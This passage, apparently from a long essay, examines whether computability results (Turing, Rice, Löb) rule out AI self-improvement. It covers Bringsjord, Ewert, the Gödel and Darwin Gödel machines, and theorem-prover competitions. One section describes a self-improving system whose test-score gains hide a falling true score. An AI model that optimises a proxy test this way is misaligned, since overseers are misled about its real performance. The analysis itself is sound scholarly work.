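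It would also be hard to tell whether the machine worked. If it were designed to solve the halting problem, engineers could check some of its "halts" answers by running the programs, but running a program can never confirm that it does not halt. An ordinary computer with a table of stored answers could also produce any finite number of right answers. People and AI systems would both have to rely on a physical theory of how the machine operates to judge whether it worked.

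### Whether superintelligence has to be super-Turing

Step 3 is the weakest part of the main argument. Chalmers replies that a system's computational class does not determine how intelligent it is. If people are in M2, then so are apes and mice, so M2 already includes very different levels of intelligence, from a mouse's to Einstein's. Bringsjord gives no reason to think that any human is close to the upper limit of intelligence in M2, so there may be plenty of room in it for AI+ and AI++. Chalmers concludes that Bringsjord's idea of intelligence is too far from the ordinary one to bear on an argument that uses the ordinary one.

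Cases that support this reply are easy to find. A chess program that loses to beginners and one that beats the world champion can run on the same computer, and both are in M2. Being in M3 is not enough to make a machine intelligent. A box that correctly answered every question of the form "Does this program halt?" and did nothing else would be in M3, but it couldn't hold a conversation, plan a journey or design another machine.

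In the 2022 interview, Bringsjord defended step 3. He argued that because machines cannot reach a higher class, they can improve only in speed, which is not what we admire in great minds. Nobody knows how fast Aristotle worked, and we don't rank Picasso above Rembrandt for painting more quickly.

This leaves out better programs. The two chess programs could examine the same number of positions per second and still differ greatly in strength. Bringsjord himself has distinguished speed from good programs, in a comment written with Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello for the collection *Singularity Hypotheses*, edited by Eden, Moor and colleagues. The comment responds to a forecast by the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, who expected history to converge on an "Omega point" in about 2040. It does not rely on undecidability. Its main objection is that the chief challenge in AI is finding the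 right programs, not getting faster computers to run them on. If so, machines in M2 can improve by getting better programs, without leaving M2.

In a longer chapter of the same book, the three authors challenge supporters of the singularity to explain how human intelligence differs from AI+ by specifying which functions each kind of machine can compute. They report that they could not find such an explanation. Better chess would not impress them, they write, because a method for playing perfect chess has long been known, and aliens who used it would merely have faster hardware than ours.

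But the method they mean works through every possible continuation of the game. As Bringsjord and Govindarajulu note in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is easy to specify but not feasible to carry out. Strong chess programs win by choosing well which continuations to examine. Machines can therefore differ in ability even if they could all compute the same functions with unlimited time.

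The novelist Vernor Vinge answered the challenge in a comment printed after the chapter. He proposed running a machine that passes a demanding version of Turing's imitation game at a much higher speed. He called this "weak superhumanity" because he expected superhuman intelligence to involve much more than speed. His proposal gives a definite standard without referring to any new computable function, but it is less than Chalmers needs for AI++, since Chalmers agrees that faster hardware alone is not enough. A more direct answer would compare results, such as how many problems from a fixed list two systems can solve in a year.

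Step 3 would be more plausible if people were in M3, because a machine that surpassed us at everything would then have to match our super-Turing abilities too. In that case, the main argument would depend on the second one.

### Whether people are in M3

Chalmers replies that there is little reason to place people in M3. He notes that Bringsjord gives no argument for doing so in the symposium paper, and that the Gödelian arguments Bringsjord has used elsewhere fail. Bringsjord rejects Penrose's argument, but he and his colleagues presented their own busy beaver argument as a Gödelian one. Their argument depends on the unsupported step from each value of Σ(n) to the next.

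In the interview, Bringsjord also argued that algorithms are finite, while set theorists reason about infinite objects far too large to put into any algorithm. But the proofs about these objects are finite, and a proof checker can verify them without storing any infinite sets.

In his remaining reply, Chalmers grants that people are in M3 and asks why AI should then be restricted to M2. If people are natural systems, there must be noncomputational processes in nature that support our intelligence. He sees no obvious reason why engineers could not use the same processes in an artificial system. Bringsjord assumes that our resources for creating AI are limited to M2 but, according to Chalmers, does not argue for this.

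The assumption is especially hard to defend for someone who believes that people are in M3, because engineers' design work would then draw on abilities above M2. People would also already be producing M3 systems by having children. This isn't engineering, since they don't understand how the process works, but it would mean that ordinary matter can be assembled into an M3 system. An engineer who could not explain the process might still be able to use living nerve cells as components.

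Bringsjord could avoid this conclusion by denying that minds are natural systems. In the Mind Matters News interview, he repeats Descartes's argument that if a thought were a physical thing, we could cut it in half. If minds are not physical, engineers may be unable to reproduce them by arranging matter. But this objection does not depend on Turing's theorem, because a non-physical mind might be impossible to build even if everything it did were computable.

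### Belief in the singularity as a matter of faith

In a longer chapter, *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic* (2012), Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello use some of the same material to reach a more modest conclusion. They argue that people who expect the singularity are fideists, who hold that one should believe certain things despite having little or no evidence for them. They compare these people with Christians who believe in miracles on faith alone, but stress that their argument doesn't mean the singularity won't happen.

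To measure how well supported a belief is, they use a scale from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. Its positive half has four grades:

- **Certain:** truths of logic, such as 1 = 1.
- **Evident:** mainly what we perceive with our senses, such as that there is a cup on the table.
- **Beyond reasonable doubt:** roughly what a court requires to convict someone of murder.
- **Probable:** just strong enough that a rational person would bet on it.

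The level below these is "counterbalanced", where a rational person wouldn't bet either way. A believer in the singularity can escape the charge of fideism with a valid argument whose premises are all at least probable. This standard is lenient, because three independent premises that each have a 70 per cent chance of being true have only about a 34 per cent chance of all being true.

The authors accept that Chalmers's argument is valid and test its premises against the scale. They start with premise 1, that there will be human-level AI, and make three suppositions:

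1. People are information-processing machines more powerful than Turing machines.
2. AI uses only standard Turing-level processing.
3. The process by which people create AI is also Turing-computable.

If all three were true, AI would never reach the human level. The authors assert only that the three are consistent with each other, not that they are true. If they are consistent, premise 1 can be false without contradiction, so it is not certain.

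Their example of a more powerful machine is the infinite-time Turing machine, which Joel David Hamkins and Andy Lewis described in 2000. It works like an ordinary Turing machine through steps 1, 2, 3 and so on. If it doesn't stop at any of these steps, it goes on to a further step that comes after all of them. At that point it returns to the first square and enters a special state. Each square whose symbol eventually stopped changing keeps that symbol, and a square that has switched between 0 and 1 without end gets a 1.

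Such a machine could solve the Entscheidungsproblem. It would put a 0 in the first square and check every possible proof to see whether any proves a given formula. If one did, the machine would change the 0 to a 1 and stop. If it reached the special state with the 0 still in place, it would have completed an infinite search without finding a proof, and could answer "not valid".

The definition of these machines is consistent, but that is no evidence that people resemble them. A neuron that fired 1,000 times a second for 80 years would fire about 2.5 trillion times, which is a finite number and so could not complete an infinite search.

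The conclusion that premise 1 is not certain is correct, but the same is true of almost every other prediction. It is logically possible that the sun will not rise tomorrow. Chalmers did not claim certainty either. Vinge makes a similar point in his comment in the book by Eden and colleagues. He writes that pure rationalism is not much use outside mathematics, and that people who plan for the future have to consider several scenarios and watch for signs of each. He adds that a little fideism among entrepreneurs is not a bad thing, since without it we would lose or delay many innovations.

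The authors then say that the same reasoning keeps all three premises from being beyond reasonable doubt, because those who place the human mind above the Turing Limit have not been proved wrong to that standard. This is a much bigger step, and consistency alone doesn't support it. An unknown twin of the accused could, without contradiction, have committed a murder, but no court would treat that as reasonable doubt without some evidence of a twin. The authors do cite evidence, Bringsjord and Zenzen's book *Superminds*, so their case here is only as strong as the arguments that people hypercompute.

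Bringsjord and his co-authors base their claim that the premises are not even probable partly on the state of AI in 2012, when machines could not write programs from mathematical specifications and a sharp toddler could converse better than any of them. They admit that this "isn't much of an argument", and current chatbots have made the comparison with toddlers out of date. Their more principled argument is the demand for a difference in computable functions, which fails for the same reason as step 3.

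In a second comment on the chapter, the futurist Michael Anissimov rejects the supposition that people exceed Turing machines. He argues that Occam's razor and decades of cognitive science favour viewing the brain as a massively parallel Turing machine. He also argues that a Turing machine could produce intelligence, based on the Church–Turing thesis and the view, which he calls nearly universal in cognitive science, that intelligence consists of mental routines that are fuzzy algorithms. He suspects that the opposite view comes from a wish to see humans as exceptional, and compares it to the older beliefs that an immaterial soul moves the body and that people are separate from the animal kingdom.

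Anissimov's argument depends on his premise about cognitive science, because the Church–Turing thesis covers only what someone can calculate by rote. He and Bringsjord disagree about whether all thinking consists of algorithms. Past mistaken claims about human uniqueness are a reason to distrust new ones, but they don't refute them. The objection also doesn't affect the consistency argument, since a supposition can be consistent without being plausible. It is more effective against the step from "not certain" to "open to reasonable doubt", where plausibility matters.

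### Wiedermann's hierarchy of cognitive systems

Bringsjord's argument uses one border, between M2 and M3. In *A computability argument against superintelligence*, the computer scientist Wiedermann (2012) instead describes an infinite hierarchy of cognitive systems. Some levels match human intelligence and others exceed it, so he does not treat superintelligence as a contradiction, but he claims that even exponential growth in computing power will not produce it.

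Wiedermann models cognitive systems as "non-uniform evolving interactive systems". In complexity theory, a non-uniform model may use a different program, or different extra information, for each input size. This can let it solve problems that no fixed Turing machine can, such as the halting problem. No single program can compute, for every n, how many programs of up to n bits halt, but a system that somehow received the right number whenever it needed one could determine whether any given program halts.

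He argues that human-level intelligence has an upper bound in a class of problems called Σ₂. It belongs to the arithmetical hierarchy, which sorts problems by the quantifiers needed to state them in terms of facts that a machine can check:

- **Σ₁ problems** ask whether there is an x with some checkable property. The Entscheidungsproblem is one, since a formula is valid exactly if there is a proof of it. The halting problem is another.
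- **Σ₂ problems** ask whether there is an x such that, for every y, some checkable property holds. One example is Turing's question of whether a machine is circular, which means that there is a step x after which it prints no digit at any later step y.

Σ₂ contains problems whose complexity grows faster than any computable function. Wiedermann concludes that exponential growth in computing power cannot help solve them or reach superintelligence.

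The statement about growth is correct, but the conclusion about superintelligence does not follow from it alone. Σ₂ also contains every decidable problem, from addition to chess, so an upper bound of Σ₂ on human abilities does not show that people can do anything a Turing machine can't. Proving that faster computers will not overtake people would require showing that people can solve the hardest problems in Σ₂. Nobody has a method that correctly answers every case of the circular-machine problem, or even of the halting problem.

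The model also gives people no clear advantage over machines. If a cognitive system gains power by changing over time and interacting with its surroundings, an AI system that developers keep retraining on new data seems to gain power in the same way. The argument counts against the view that superintelligence will come from hardware growth alone. This view is narrower than Chalmers's argument, in which better designs matter at least as much as faster computers.

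### Whether physics allows super-Turing machines

Nobody has built a super-Turing machine, and nobody has proved that one is physically impossible. The best-known proposals each need something infinite.

Some hypercomputers would have to complete infinitely many steps in a finite time. A computer that took half a second on its first step, a quarter of a second on its second, and so on could complete an infinite search in one second. But its 144th step would take less than 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds, a scale at which physicists expect present theories of space and time to break down.

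A subtler version uses general relativity, in which time can pass at different rates for different observers. In 2002 Gábor Etesi and István Németi proposed leaving an ordinary computer in orbit around a large rotating black hole while an observer falls in. In an idealised model of such a black hole, the observer can receive signals from the computer's entire infinite future within a finite time. The computer sends a signal if its search succeeds, so an observer who has received none by the end of that time knows that the search never succeeds. The computer would need unlimited memory and energy, and the black hole would have to last for ever, although physicists expect black holes to evaporate. The incoming radiation would also become so energetic that it would probably destroy the observer.

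Other proposals need infinite precision. In the 1990s Hava Siegelmann proved that a neural network can compute more than a Turing machine can if its connection strengths are real numbers with infinitely many exact digits. A single such number could store the answer to every case of the halting problem, with a 1 as its nth binary digit if program n halts and a 0 if it doesn't. But reading just the first 100 answers would require measuring the connection strength to about one part in 10³⁰, and random noise in real devices obscures such small differences. Martin Davis objected that such networks produce uncomputable results only because their designer put uncomputable numbers in.

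Quantum mechanics appears to involve real randomness, and an endless series of random coin tosses is almost certain to be a sequence that no Turing machine can print. But coin tosses do not let a machine solve problems with definite right answers that a Turing machine cannot solve. In 1956 Karel de Leeuw, Edward Moore, Claude Shannon and Norman Shapiro proved, in effect, that if a machine using coin tosses has a positive chance of answering every case of a problem correctly, an ordinary Turing machine can solve the problem too.

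Robin Gandy, a former student of Turing's, proved in 1980 that a large class of mechanical devices cannot compute anything a Turing machine cannot. His theorem covers devices that work in discrete, predictable steps, with a lower limit on the size of their parts and an upper limit on the speed of signals between them. It does not cover continuous devices, so it does not settle whether physics allows a machine that can compute more. Still, the available evidence suggests that no usable super-Turing machine can exist.

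Bringsjord's argument has difficulties whether or not physics allows machines in M3. If it does not, then people are in M2, provided that their minds are physical. The whole range of intelligence from a mouse to Einstein then lies within M2, and a machine in M2 could be much more intelligent than Einstein. The theorem that M2 cannot create M3 would be true but would not rule out AI++.

If physics allows super-Turing machines, an ordinary computer might direct the construction of one, and anyone who believes the brain is such a machine already has an example to study. The argument succeeds only if super-Turing processes exist in people but no engineer or machine can use them, and nothing in Turing's theorem supports that.

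## Whether a program can build or verify a better program

Bringsjord's argument does not rule out ordinary computers improving within M2, but two other arguments are against self-improvement itself. The programmer Winston Ewert argues that a program can never write a program more capable than itself. Other authors use Rice's theorem to argue that a program could not reliably recognise a better successor even if it wrote one.

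### Ewert's argument from the halting problem

Ewert set out his argument in a chapter of the 2023 book *Minding the Brain*, and an excerpt later appeared online as *Programmer* (Ewert, 2024). Unlike Lucas, Penrose and Bringsjord, he accepts that human problem-solving is an algorithm, although he thinks consciousness is something more. As evidence, he cites the busy beaver problem, where researchers found the first few values and then got stuck, as he would expect of an algorithm near its limits.

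He restated the argument in a 2025 interview, which ID the Future's *Why AI and Darwinian Theory Share the Same Computational Limits* (2026) rebroadcast. In steps, it runs:

1. Any question that a mind can answer can be turned into a question about whether some program halts. For example, a program that looks for an even number that is not the sum of two primes halts exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is false.
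2. A mind is therefore a "partial halting detector", which classifies some programs correctly and not others. Ewert measures an algorithm's sophistication by its power as a detector.
3. To build a detector, one has to know that it is correct. This is a halting question too, because a program that searches for a mistake by the detector halts exactly if there is one.
4. No detector can correctly classify every program built from itself, since one such program asks the detector what it will do and then does the opposite.
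5. So a detector can confirm only less powerful detectors, and an algorithm can create only less sophisticated algorithms.

Ewert concludes that AI will come ever closer to human intelligence but never match it, and that there will be no singularity. He also concludes that something more intelligent must have created the human mind, and that the ultimate source cannot be an algorithm. The theorem behind step 4 is standard, but he describes step 5 as basically his own idea.

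### Why the conclusion does not follow

Taken literally, the claim that an algorithm can create only less sophisticated algorithms is false. A program of a few lines can print every string of one bit, then every string of two bits, and so on. Every program is a string of bits, so this one eventually prints every program that anybody could write, including the most capable. It does this without being able to detect whether any program halts, since it only prints strings and does not classify them.

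Ewert could answer that the lister doesn't pick out the good programs. That answer relies on step 3, where the builder has to know that its product is correct. But a program can also improve a detector in a way that is easy to verify. Let D be a detector that always finishes, is never wrong, and may answer "don't know". Build a second detector, D*, as follows:

1. Ask D about the program. If D answers "halts" or "runs forever", give the same answer.
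2. If D answers "don't know", run the program for a million steps. Answer "halts" if it stops in that time, and "don't know" otherwise.

D* settles everything that D settles, and more if its step limit is high enough. It makes no mistakes unless D does. There is always more to settle, because any such detector answers "don't know" about infinitely many programs that do halt. A short program could write D*, then keep doubling the step limit to produce new detectors forever. By Ewert's measure, the detectors would become more sophisticated again and again.

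One can see that D* is at least as good as D without proving that D is correct. Step 4 shows that a detector cannot classify every program built from itself, but this does not rule out a detector confirming an improvement on itself.

Ewert grants something very similar in Mind Matters' *The Human Mind's Sophisticated Algorithm And Its Implications* (2025), where he says that one can always expand a halting detector by adding another pattern of programs known to halt or not to halt. He uses this to argue that human abilities may be algorithmic, but it also means that algorithms can be extended. One such pattern is that a program that returns to exactly the same state, with the same memory, will run forever. This can be proved in a sentence and covers infinitely many programs.

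In the same interview, he objects that anyone who can evaluate an addition to an intelligence must already be that intelligent. He confuses proving that a method works with being able to carry it out. A person can prove that a program multiplies correctly without being able to multiply a pair of million-digit numbers.

### What a program's length limits

A true theorem comes close to Ewert's claim. The description length of a string is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints it. If program P prints x when given the input y, then "run P on y" is a description of x. Therefore

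description length of x ≤ length of P + length of y + c,

where c is a small constant. A program of 1,000 bits with no input can never print a string whose description length is a million bits, however long it runs.

The lister does not violate this limit. Its whole output has a short description, but singling out one program requires giving its position in the list, which usually takes about as many bits as the program itself.

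An article in Scientific American uses the limit to prove that the halting problem is undecidable. If a program could solve it, then an N-bit program P could find all the halting programs of up to 100N bits, run them, and print a number that none of them prints. But P is one of those programs, which is a contradiction.

The limit also applies to a series of programs in which each writes the next without outside data. The first program and the number n are enough to describe the nth program. Since even the number one million takes only 20 bits to write, the description length hardly grows. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) lists Mahoney's 2010 logarithmic limit on growth among the constraints on self-improvement, but concludes that they do not rule it out.

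Description length does limit a program's ability to decide which programs halt. Bienvenu and colleagues explained that a program classifying every program of up to n bits as halting or not must be about n bits long. If a series starts with a million-bit program and receives no data, none of its first million members will classify every program of up to two million bits. This part of Ewert's claim is correct, but the limit is remote. Researchers know the busy beaver numbers only for machines whose whole table fits in fewer than 100 bits, while a large AI model takes up many billions of bits.

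For most purposes, description length is a poor measure of ability. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a description length of about a million bits, but they can't do anything. A system can also become far more capable while its description length hardly changes. DeepMind's AlphaZero started with the rules of chess and random play, and became stronger than any human by playing against itself. Its trained network contains millions of numbers, but the training program and the random choices it used determine them all. If those choices came from a short random seed, the superhuman player has almost the same description length as the beginner.

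A program that takes data from the world is less restricted, because the limit rises with the length of its input. Each new measurement or experimental result can add something the program could not have worked out by itself. Finite data still does not take the program beyond the Turing limit, since a programmer could have written the same data into the code. In *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, Lu (2026) proves a general version of this result. An agent may rewrite its problem-solver, its tests and its method of improvement, but every problem it then decides belongs to the same computability class as before, unless it gains access to a source of answers outside that class. Lu adds that this sets no upper limit on practical improvement.

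### Rice's theorem and arbitrary successors

The argument from verification starts from Rice's theorem of 1953. According to the theorem, no program can decide, for every program, whether that program has a given non-trivial property of input-output behaviour, meaning a property that some programs have and others don't. The argument is compatible with a program writing a better one.

The proof shows that a test for the property could be used to solve the halting problem. Suppose a test could tell whether any given program always replies to a chess position with a legal move. For any program M, we can write a new program that first runs M and then, if M halts, plays legal chess by a method known to work. The new program always replies with a legal move if and only if M halts, so the test would tell us whether M halts.

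Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, apply this idea to self-improvement. They consider an automatic gate that must accept or reject each proposed successor to the current program. Their measure of quality is deliberately simple: a program scores 1 if it halts and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and otherwise it scores 0. Suppose that the current program scores 0. They construct a candidate that runs the gate on its own code and then does the opposite of what the gate's decision calls for:

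- If the gate accepts the candidate, the candidate outputs 0. The gate has accepted a program that is no better.
- If the gate rejects the candidate, the candidate outputs 1. The gate has rejected a real improvement.

So no gate that always finishes can accept all real improvements and nothing else. Moser and colleagues prove that letting the gate make random choices doesn't help if its chance of error must stay below one third in every case. Requiring the gate only to pick one improvement from any list that contains one doesn't help either. Keeping the gate's code secret may prevent an adversary from constructing the bad candidate, but the candidate still exists.

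They note that the theorem does not apply to a gate that consults a person, because a person is not a computable procedure that always finishes. The exemption fails if human judgement follows some program and always ends in a decision, because the same construction then produces a candidate that the person would misjudge. Engineers may therefore also lack a perfect test for improvements, yet they have improved software for decades.

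It is easy to avoid accepting bad successors or to avoid rejecting good ones, but harder to avoid both. A gate that rejects everything, for instance, never accepts a bad successor. A useful gate rejects many good candidates but accepts enough of them for progress to continue. Chalmers's argument needs only a finite run of improvements, so it can tolerate many such rejections.

### Programs that come with a proof

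Rice's theorem concerns arbitrary programs, but a designer can choose which programs to write. Suppose an engineer replaces a program's slow method of sorting lists with a faster one that has been proved to give the same results. The engineer doesn't need a test that works for every sorting program, because the proof about the new method is enough. An AI system could make the same replacement in its own code.

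*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) develops this point for AI systems that must meet some requirement on their outputs. By Rice's theorem, no program can determine for every system whether it meets the requirement. But designers can build infinitely many systems that meet it if they start with components that provably do and combine them only in ways that provably preserve it.

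One of their examples is the property of always halting. Each layer of an ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and other simple operations, so a network with finitely many layers always halts. A language model that produces words until it produces an end marker is not guaranteed to halt, but developers can guarantee it by stopping the model after a fixed number of steps. If an outer loop calls the model repeatedly, as in an AI agent, that loop needs its own limit.

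Another example is a filter that checks each output and replaces any that fails with a safe default. The combined system always meets the requirement, provided that the original system and the filter both halt. This guarantee depends on how well the filter checks the requirement, and a system that often falls back on the default may not be very useful. Proving that a successor obeys a rule is also easier than proving that it is more intelligent, because nobody has a complete formal definition of intelligence.

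### How far Rice's theorem reaches

In 2021 Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues used Rice's theorem to argue that no general procedure can decide whether a machine is superintelligent. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, disputes this use of the theorem. Rice's theorem covers only properties that depend on which output a program gives for each input, not how the program produces that output or how long it takes. Some properties outside the theorem's scope are easy for a machine to decide, such as whether a Turing machine has exactly ten states.

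Fox argues that intelligence plausibly involves time. If ChatGPT had taken a year to answer each question, people would have been less inclined to call it intelligent, even if its answers were the same. If intelligence does involve time, Rice's theorem alone does not establish that it is undecidable.

Fox is right about Rice's theorem, but this does not make a general test possible, because a property outside the theorem's scope may still be undecidable, as Fox acknowledges. Turing's printing problem is an example, since whether a machine ever prints 0 while running need not affect its final output. Speed can be undecidable too. For any program M, one can write another program that, given an input of length n, runs M for n steps. If M has not halted by then, the new program stops at once. Otherwise it wastes 2ⁿ steps before stopping. The new program is fast on all long inputs exactly if M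 never halts, so no procedure can decide for every program whether it stays fast as its inputs grow.

A program can, however, be checked against a fixed list of inputs with a time limit for each. For example, running a program for at most 1,000 minutes shows whether it answers 1,000 given questions correctly within a minute each.

### What limited tests can miss

Moser and colleagues prove that limiting the tests restores the missing guarantees. If the gate considers only a finite number of candidates, each for a limited time, it can run them all and find an improvement in the limited score whenever one exists. The candidate that does the opposite of the gate's decision now fails the test, because it would have to run the whole gate inside itself, which takes longer than the time limit.

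But the limited score may not reflect what the designer wants. Moser and colleagues describe a series of programs in which every accepted change makes the true score worse. With ten tasks, it works like this:

| | Solved within the time limit | Solved too late | Not solved | Test score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| After 1 change | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| After 2 changes | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
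| After 5 changes | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each change makes one slow solution fast and loses another slow solution. The test cannot detect the loss because its time limit excludes slow solutions. Moser and colleagues recommend repeating the test from time to time with a longer limit, which would reveal the loss. The example involves nothing undecidable, but it shows a practical risk for any system that improves itself by its score on a test. The same risk exists when people design the improvements.

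Limited tests also can't certify that a system will do well on every future task. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) concludes that an agent with limited resources cannot in general verify internally that it or its successor satisfies a definition of general intelligence that covers unseen tasks. The paper accepts that the agent may still improve on the tasks it can observe.

Lu's experiments show the difference between certainty and good performance. A learner asked a teacher for the answers to yes-or-no questions until it no longer needed the teacher. Some of the questions needed to determine the whole rule came up very rarely. In the condition where they were rarest, a learner that stopped once tests indicated an error rate of at most 2 per cent could stop in about 91 per cent of trials, with an average error of about 0.3 per cent. A learner that waited until the questions it happened to receive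 guaranteed every future answer could stop in only about 5 per cent of trials. The argument for a singularity requires successors that perform better, which is much closer to achieving a low error rate in tests than to guaranteeing every answer.

### The Gödel machine

In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a self-improving system containing a program that searches for proofs about the machine's own code. The machine may rewrite any part of that code, including the search program, but only after it has proved that the change will increase its expected utility, a number that measures how well it is expected to achieve its goals.

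If its axioms are true, the machine never makes a change that lowers its expected utility. Moser and colleagues prove that any gate of this kind must also miss infinitely many real improvements. A machine that goes through all possible proofs can list every change the gate would accept. But no machine can list all the real improvements. Under their simple score, some changes are improvements only because the current program never halts, and no machine can list all the programs that never halt. If the gate missed only finitely many improvements, a programmer could complete the machine's list by adding them by hand, so it must miss infinitely many.

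This makes the Gödel machine cautious, but it does not stop it from improving. It can still prove the benefits of infinitely many changes, such as replacing a slow method with a faster one that gives the same results. If it gets stuck, useful proofs may be too hard to find, or its axioms may leave out relevant facts.

Missing facts are a serious problem in practice. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that nobody can prove whether most changes to a modern AI system will help. Even a seemingly useful change, such as giving a programming agent a new testing tool, could confuse the language model that has to use the tool. Whether the tool helps depends on how developers trained the model and on the tasks it will face. This difficulty arises because there is no exact theory of trained models and their surroundings, so it would remain even if every problem in logic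 were decidable.

### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

A system that relies on proof faces a further problem when its successor will also rely on proof. Suppose an AI system that reasons in a formal system F is designing a successor that will take an action only after proving in F that the action is safe. The first system can't check every future action in advance, so it would try to argue: "My successor will act only if F proves that the action is safe. Whatever F proves is true. So the action will be safe."

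F cannot justify the middle sentence. Martin Löb proved in 1955 that if F proves "if F proves S, then S is true" for some statement S, then F already proves S. The proof takes four steps:

1. Suppose that F proves "if F proves S, then S is true".
2. Add the axiom "S is false" to F. The enlarged system proves that F does not prove S.
3. This amounts to a proof that the enlarged system is consistent, because adding "S is false" to F leads to a contradiction only if F proves S.
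4. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, the enlarged system must then be inconsistent, which means that F proves S.

Let S be the statement "this action is safe". The system can prove that it may rely on the successor's proof of S only if it can already prove S itself. It therefore cannot give general approval to a successor with the same axioms. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this difficulty, now known as the Löbian obstacle, in 2013.

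The obstacle still allows a finite series of trusted successors. Let F₀ be a basic set of axioms. Let F₁ be F₀ plus the axiom that whatever F₀ proves is true, let F₂ add the same axiom about F₁, and so on up to F₁₀₀. A system that reasons in F₁₀₀ can approve a successor that reasons in F₉₉, which can approve one that reasons in F₉₈, and so on for 100 generations, about as many as Chalmers needs. Each generation has slightly weaker axioms than the last but may have faster hardware and far better ways of finding proofs.

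A system can also rely on something weaker than proof. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* mentions an approach by Paul Christiano and colleagues that replaces certainty with probabilities and partly avoids the obstacle. The paper's own approach requires only approximate trust over a limited period, not exact self-verification. Chalmers's argument about Ruth implies that people cannot be certain that their own beliefs are consistent either, yet they train students and design computers.

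### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues replaced proof with tests. Their Darwin Gödel Machine starts with a single programming agent, which consists of a language model and some Python code that lets the model run commands and edit files. The agent improves itself by rewriting the Python code. The system keeps an archive of agents and repeats the following cycle:

1. It picks a parent from the archive. Agents with high scores and few offspring have the best chance, but every agent has some chance.
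2. The parent examines records of its own performance on programming tasks and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent adds the feature to a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent, first on 10 tasks and then, if it does well enough, on more.
5. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

Zhang and colleagues ran 80 cycles on each of two benchmarks. On SWE-bench, which consists of real problems from Python projects, the share of tasks solved rose from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. Among other changes, the agents gave themselves more precise editing tools and learned to make several attempts at a task and choose the best.

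Two comparisons indicate that the gains came from letting better agents design their successors and from keeping earlier agents available. Progress soon slowed when the original agent made all the changes. It also suffered when the system kept only the latest working agent, because one bad change made later improvements harder. The line that led to the best SWE-bench agent included two agents that scored lower than their parents. A rule that accepted only immediate improvements would have rejected both.

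Selecting agents by their test scores exaggerates the gains somewhat. The best Polyglot agent solved 38.0 per cent of the 50 tasks used during the search but only 30.7 per cent of the full benchmark. Still, much of the improvement carried over to new conditions. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's score, although the search never tested it on Polyglot. When Zhang and colleagues switched to a newer language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original code solved 19.0 per cent of SWE-bench tasks and the improved code solved 59.5 per cent.

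These results contradict the idea that a program can write only less capable programs, at least if ability means solving programming tasks. Ewert could reply that the ability came from people, who had trained the language model and written the tests. The model and the procedure for choosing parents stayed fixed during the experiment, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the model's abilities limit the whole system. The experiment therefore shows that a program can improve part of itself over many generations, but not that such improvement can continue indefinitely or speed up.

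Later systems change more of the process. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by how promising its whole line of descendants is, not by its own score alone. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that a system called Hyperagents can also rewrite the procedure it uses to modify itself, and that it has improved its performance in several fields.

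## How provers, termination checkers and language models do on undecidable problems

An AI system that rewrites its own code would often face instances of undecidable problems, such as whether a new program always finishes or whether a conclusion follows from its premises. Turing's theorem implies that any reliable method leaves some of these instances unanswered, but it doesn't determine how often those come up. Researchers can estimate this by running software on large collections of problems.

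### How a theorem prover works

Most provers for first-order logic look for a refutation. To prove a formula, the prover assumes that it is false and tries to derive a contradiction. Take the sentence "If there is someone whom everybody admires, then everybody admires someone." If it is false, there must be a person m whom everybody admires and a person c who admires nobody. The prover writes this as two short statements called clauses, in which x and y stand for anybody:

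1. A(x, m)
2. ¬A(c, y)

It then looks for substitutions that make the clauses contradict each other. If x is c and y is m, the first clause becomes "c admires m" and the second becomes "c does not admire m", so the original sentence is valid.

The converse, "If everybody admires someone, then there is someone whom everybody admires," turns out differently. If it is false, everybody admires someone, but for each person there is somebody who doesn't admire them. Let f(x) be someone whom x admires, and g(y) someone who does not admire y:

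1. A(x, f(x))
2. ¬A(g(y), y)

For these to clash, x would have to be g(y), and y would have to be the same expression as f(g(y)). No substitution achieves this, because f(g(y)) is always longer than whatever replaces y. The prover has nothing left to derive, so it stops and reports that the sentence is not valid.

Harder formulas produce clauses that combine into new clauses, often without end. A prover therefore selects which clauses to combine next and which to discard as redundant. Two provers with the same rules of logic can differ greatly in what they prove within a minute because they make these selections differently.

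### The theorem-proving competition

Developers compare their provers every year at the CADE ATP System Competition (CASC). The problems come from a public library called Thousands of Problems for Theorem Provers, and TPTP, the library's website, publishes the scores. The leading prover in July 2025 was Vampire, developed at TU Wien with several other universities:

| Kind of problem | Number set | Solved by Vampire 5.0 | Solved by the best prover other than Vampire |
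|---|---|---|---|
| First-order theorems | 500 | 455 (91%) | 402 (80%) |
| Non-theorems, in a version of first-order logic with types | 150 | 110 (73%) | 86 (57%) |
| Bernays–Schönfinkel class | 200 | 186 (93%) | 168 (84%) |

Vampire took under seven seconds on average for the first-order theorems it solved. The previous year's version solved slightly more theorems, 466.

The last row of the table covers the Bernays–Schönfinkel class, which is decidable, so a program with enough time could settle all 200 problems. Vampire missed 14 of them, or 7 per cent, compared with 9 per cent of first-order theorems in general. The comparison is rough because the two sets of problems differ in other ways, but it suggests that provers mostly fail because they run out of time. Vampire must have missed the 45 first-order theorems for this reason, since an exhaustive search would eventually find a proof of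 each.

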